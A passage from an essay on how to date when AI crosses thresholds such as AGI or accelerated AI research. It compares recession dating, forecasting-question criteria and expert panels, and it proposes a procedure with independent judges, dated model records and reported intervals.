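The committee waits partly because government statisticians revise their first figures, sometimes by a lot. It also has to see what happens next, because two bad months may be noise and an apparent recovery may be only a pause in the decline. When the committee announced in September 2010 that the recession had ended in June 2009, it explained that the recovery had been long and strong enough for any new decline to count as a separate recession.

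Both reasons apply to AI. METR has already corrected its time horizons for a statistical mistake, and a single surprising score may come from an unusual harness. A committee for AI could therefore require the next two or three models to clear the threshold too before accepting that AI had crossed it.

The table shows the disadvantage of waiting. When the committee announced in April 1991 that a recession had begun, the recession was already over. Governments and central banks can tolerate this delay because they watch faster indicators. One is the rule proposed by the economist Claudia Sahm, which signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The rule can raise false alarms, as it did in mid-2024, when the economy kept growing. But policymakers who act on it can reverse a mistake, and the committee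 can take its time because nobody's safety depends on its answer.

AI researchers could separate the two jobs in the same way, with an early alarm for deciding on precautions and a slower verdict for the historical record. Choosing the alarm would be harder for them than for economists, who can test a proposed indicator against the more than thirty recessions the bureau lists since 1854. AI researchers would have no earlier arrival of AGI to test theirs against. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field also lacks resolved forecasts against which to check its methods.

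### Forecasting questions with fixed criteria

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, leaves much less to judgment. Its questions state in advance what has to happen for them to resolve, meaning that the site declares an answer and scores the forecasts. One question, from 2020, asks when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. A single system has to do four things:

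- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver prize in the Loebner competition, an annual contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what the pronouns in ambiguous sentences refer to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, by reading images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
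- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

A second question, about a fully general system, has harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can also send images and audio, and it must have the robotic skill to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first attempt. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it must average 90 percent and score at least 75 percent in every subject.

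Nobody can reinterpret these criteria to suit a product launch, and thousands of people can forecast the same event. But fixed criteria can give a late date for reasons that have little to do with ability. The Loebner competition has not taken place since 2019. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, which would disqualify it even if it could have done as well without them, and only its developer could check how many it had seen. Developers may also see no reason to spend time on an old video game. The weak question could therefore stay open for years after AI had all four abilities.

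Test questions can be faulty. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports errors in 57 percent of the virology questions examined. A system that knew virology perfectly could lose marks for disagreeing with a wrong answer key, and a low score in one subject is enough to miss the criterion.

Fixed criteria can also give a date that is too early. A company could train a model for the four weak tasks and satisfy the question with a system that was poor at most paid work. Because the questions require a public announcement, a system that a laboratory kept secret would not satisfy them.

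### Asking a panel later

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, instead bases the answer to its AGI question on whether most of its panelists later agree that AGI exists. The panelists can consider abilities that nobody thought to list in advance, and they can ignore a high score that plainly means little.

The drawback is that the result depends on opinions, which may stay divided for a long time. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI. They also report that the framing of a question can move forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Forecasters also have to predict what their colleagues will believe, as well as what AI will be able to do.

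A rule based on agreement also builds the recognition lag into the date. If AI met the definition in 2030 but most panelists accepted this only in 2033, the question would resolve to 2033. Once a majority had formed, the institute could correct for this by also asking the panelists for their best estimate of when AI first met the definition.

### A procedure for AI

The best features of these approaches can work together. Metaculus fixes its criteria early, the recession committee waits for better data, and a panel can use judgment where a test fails. Anyone who wants a credible date for an AI threshold could proceed as follows:

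1. Write down the criteria and the aggregation rule before seeing the results. The document should specify the harness, the people or past period used for comparison, and how sure the judges have to be.
2. Name judges who don't gain from an early or a late date, and give them the right to publish.
3. Have laboratories keep dated records of every significant model, including those they never release.
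4. Report an interval instead of a single day.
5. Publish the dissenting judgments, with the reasons for them.

Even criteria that sound concrete can be ambiguous. One of the triggers Sarma and colleagues recommend for rethinking plans is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. Anthropic had passed the trigger if collaboration counts as substantial automation, but was about halfway there if Claude has to lead the work.

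#### Judges and records

AI companies have reasons to prefer one date over another. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps, such as making its AI harder to steal, by the time it reaches its threshold for accelerating research. The later the company dates the crossing, the more time it has to finish these steps. But an AI company may also want an early date to impress investors.

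Good judges can still work under terms that let a company suppress their findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact it. Anthropic did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but a company with a veto can suppress the most critical reviews, and readers who see only the published ones can't tell whether it has. METR expected different terms for future work.

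Dated records matter because some important models never reach the public. Anthropic disclosed in its August 14, 2026 risk report that it had no plans to release Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A history based only on released products would omit that model. Old records can also change the baseline for measuring progress. The Indian Express reports that METR identified an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022. A model that old can help show how fast the company was improving before AI gave it much help.

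A laboratory that considers its records too sensitive to publish could deposit sealed copies with an outside body. The records should give separate dates for the end of training, the first internal use and any release, since months can pass between them.

#### Turning judgments into an interval

Suppose nine judges apply the same written criteria to the same records. Eight of them date the crossing to January, March, April, April, June, July, September and December of the same year, while the ninth thinks AI hasn't crossed the threshold yet. The judges can find the median by putting the answers in order, with "not yet" last, and taking the fifth, which is June. They can't calculate an average, because "not yet" isn't a date.

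If they also drop the two earliest and two latest answers, the remaining five run from April to September. A good summary is "between April and September, most likely around June, with one judge unconvinced." It shows the spread, and a reader can see that moving one vote would barely change the middle date.

The ninth judge's reasons are worth publishing because she may have noticed a problem that the others missed. Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press that METR's team had some internal disagreements about Anthropic's acceleration. When judges differ, readers learn most from each judge's figure and the assumption behind it. Repeating a test may resolve a disagreement about its result, but more testing won't resolve a disagreement about what "most work" means.

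### Hindsight and moving criteria

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Before Richard Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When they later tried to recall their estimates, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

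Something similar may distort the history of AI. After METR published its findings on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project and other forecasters revised their expectations. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of them should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration in public. He has a point about the public statements, but METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the conclusion was probably less obvious beforehand than it looks now. The only fair way to find out who expected the acceleration is to compare forecasts written at the time.

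In hindsight, people also date changes by the events they remember. Many would date the arrival of capable chatbots to November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Yet OpenAI said at the time that the underlying model came from a series that had finished training early that year. If people one day settle on September 2026 for AGI, they should check that they didn't choose it just because they remember a famous product launch.

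Judges can also change the date by changing the criteria. They may decide that a test never mattered after AI has passed it, which makes the date later, or define AGI as roughly what a new model can already do, which makes it earlier. Sometimes a change is justified, as the reading comprehension benchmark shows. The safest response is to apply both the old and the new criteria to the same records and publish both dates, so that readers can see how much the change moved the date.

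Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's policy since its previous risk report. The update may well have been an improvement, but anyone comparing the February and August verdicts has to check that any difference between them isn't due to the new threshold.

The wording allows different dates even if nobody changes it again. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". If the "pre-AI-assisted" rate means the pace Anthropic would have now without AI, then by METR's estimates the company was probably still slightly short of the threshold in October 2026.

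Another reader might take the phrase to mean the pace of 2023, when the public frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was rising about half as fast as it did later. If Anthropic's pace followed the same pattern, the company is now improving its models more than three times as fast as it did in 2023, and it crossed the threshold long ago. Both readers could accept every measurement and still give different dates.

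### How long recognition has taken so far

The table applies the procedure's basic distinction, between when something happened and when people found out, to four cases from this period.

| Event | When it happened | When it was found | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress at the public frontier, measured by the ECI | About April 2024 | With data to December 2025 | About 20 months |
| Faster progress at Anthropic | From October 2025 | Reported November 5, 2026 | About 13 months |
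| Anthropic plausibly crosses its early-warning threshold | By July 15, 2026 | Reported November 5, 2026 | At least 113 days, if it happened |
| AGI, as claimed for GPT-6 Astra | September 2026, according to the claim | Claimed at once, still disputed | None for the claim; unknown for agreement |

The lags are less exact than they look because the dates of the events are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the first event runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so the corresponding lag ranges from 16 to 33 months.

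Statistical noise explains only part of the first two delays. Under favorable assumptions, a judge could detect a doubling of the pace within three to nine months. For the 2024 speedup, researchers also lacked a good tool, since they published the method behind the ECI only in 2025. For Anthropic, they lacked access, and METR started its assessment in August 2026, about ten months after the acceleration began.

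The third case shows how much of a lag can come from disclosure. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's August report already said it seemed plausible that the company was improving its models at more than twice the old pace. Anthropic therefore saw the possibility within about 30 days of July 15, and METR reported it publicly 83 days later. If the pace had doubled, Anthropic made as much progress in those 113 days as it once would have in about seven and a half months.

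Nobody can calculate the lag for the AGI claim yet. If most judges agree in September 2028 that Astra qualified, the lag will have been two years. If they choose a later model, Brockman and Huang will have announced AGI before it arrived.
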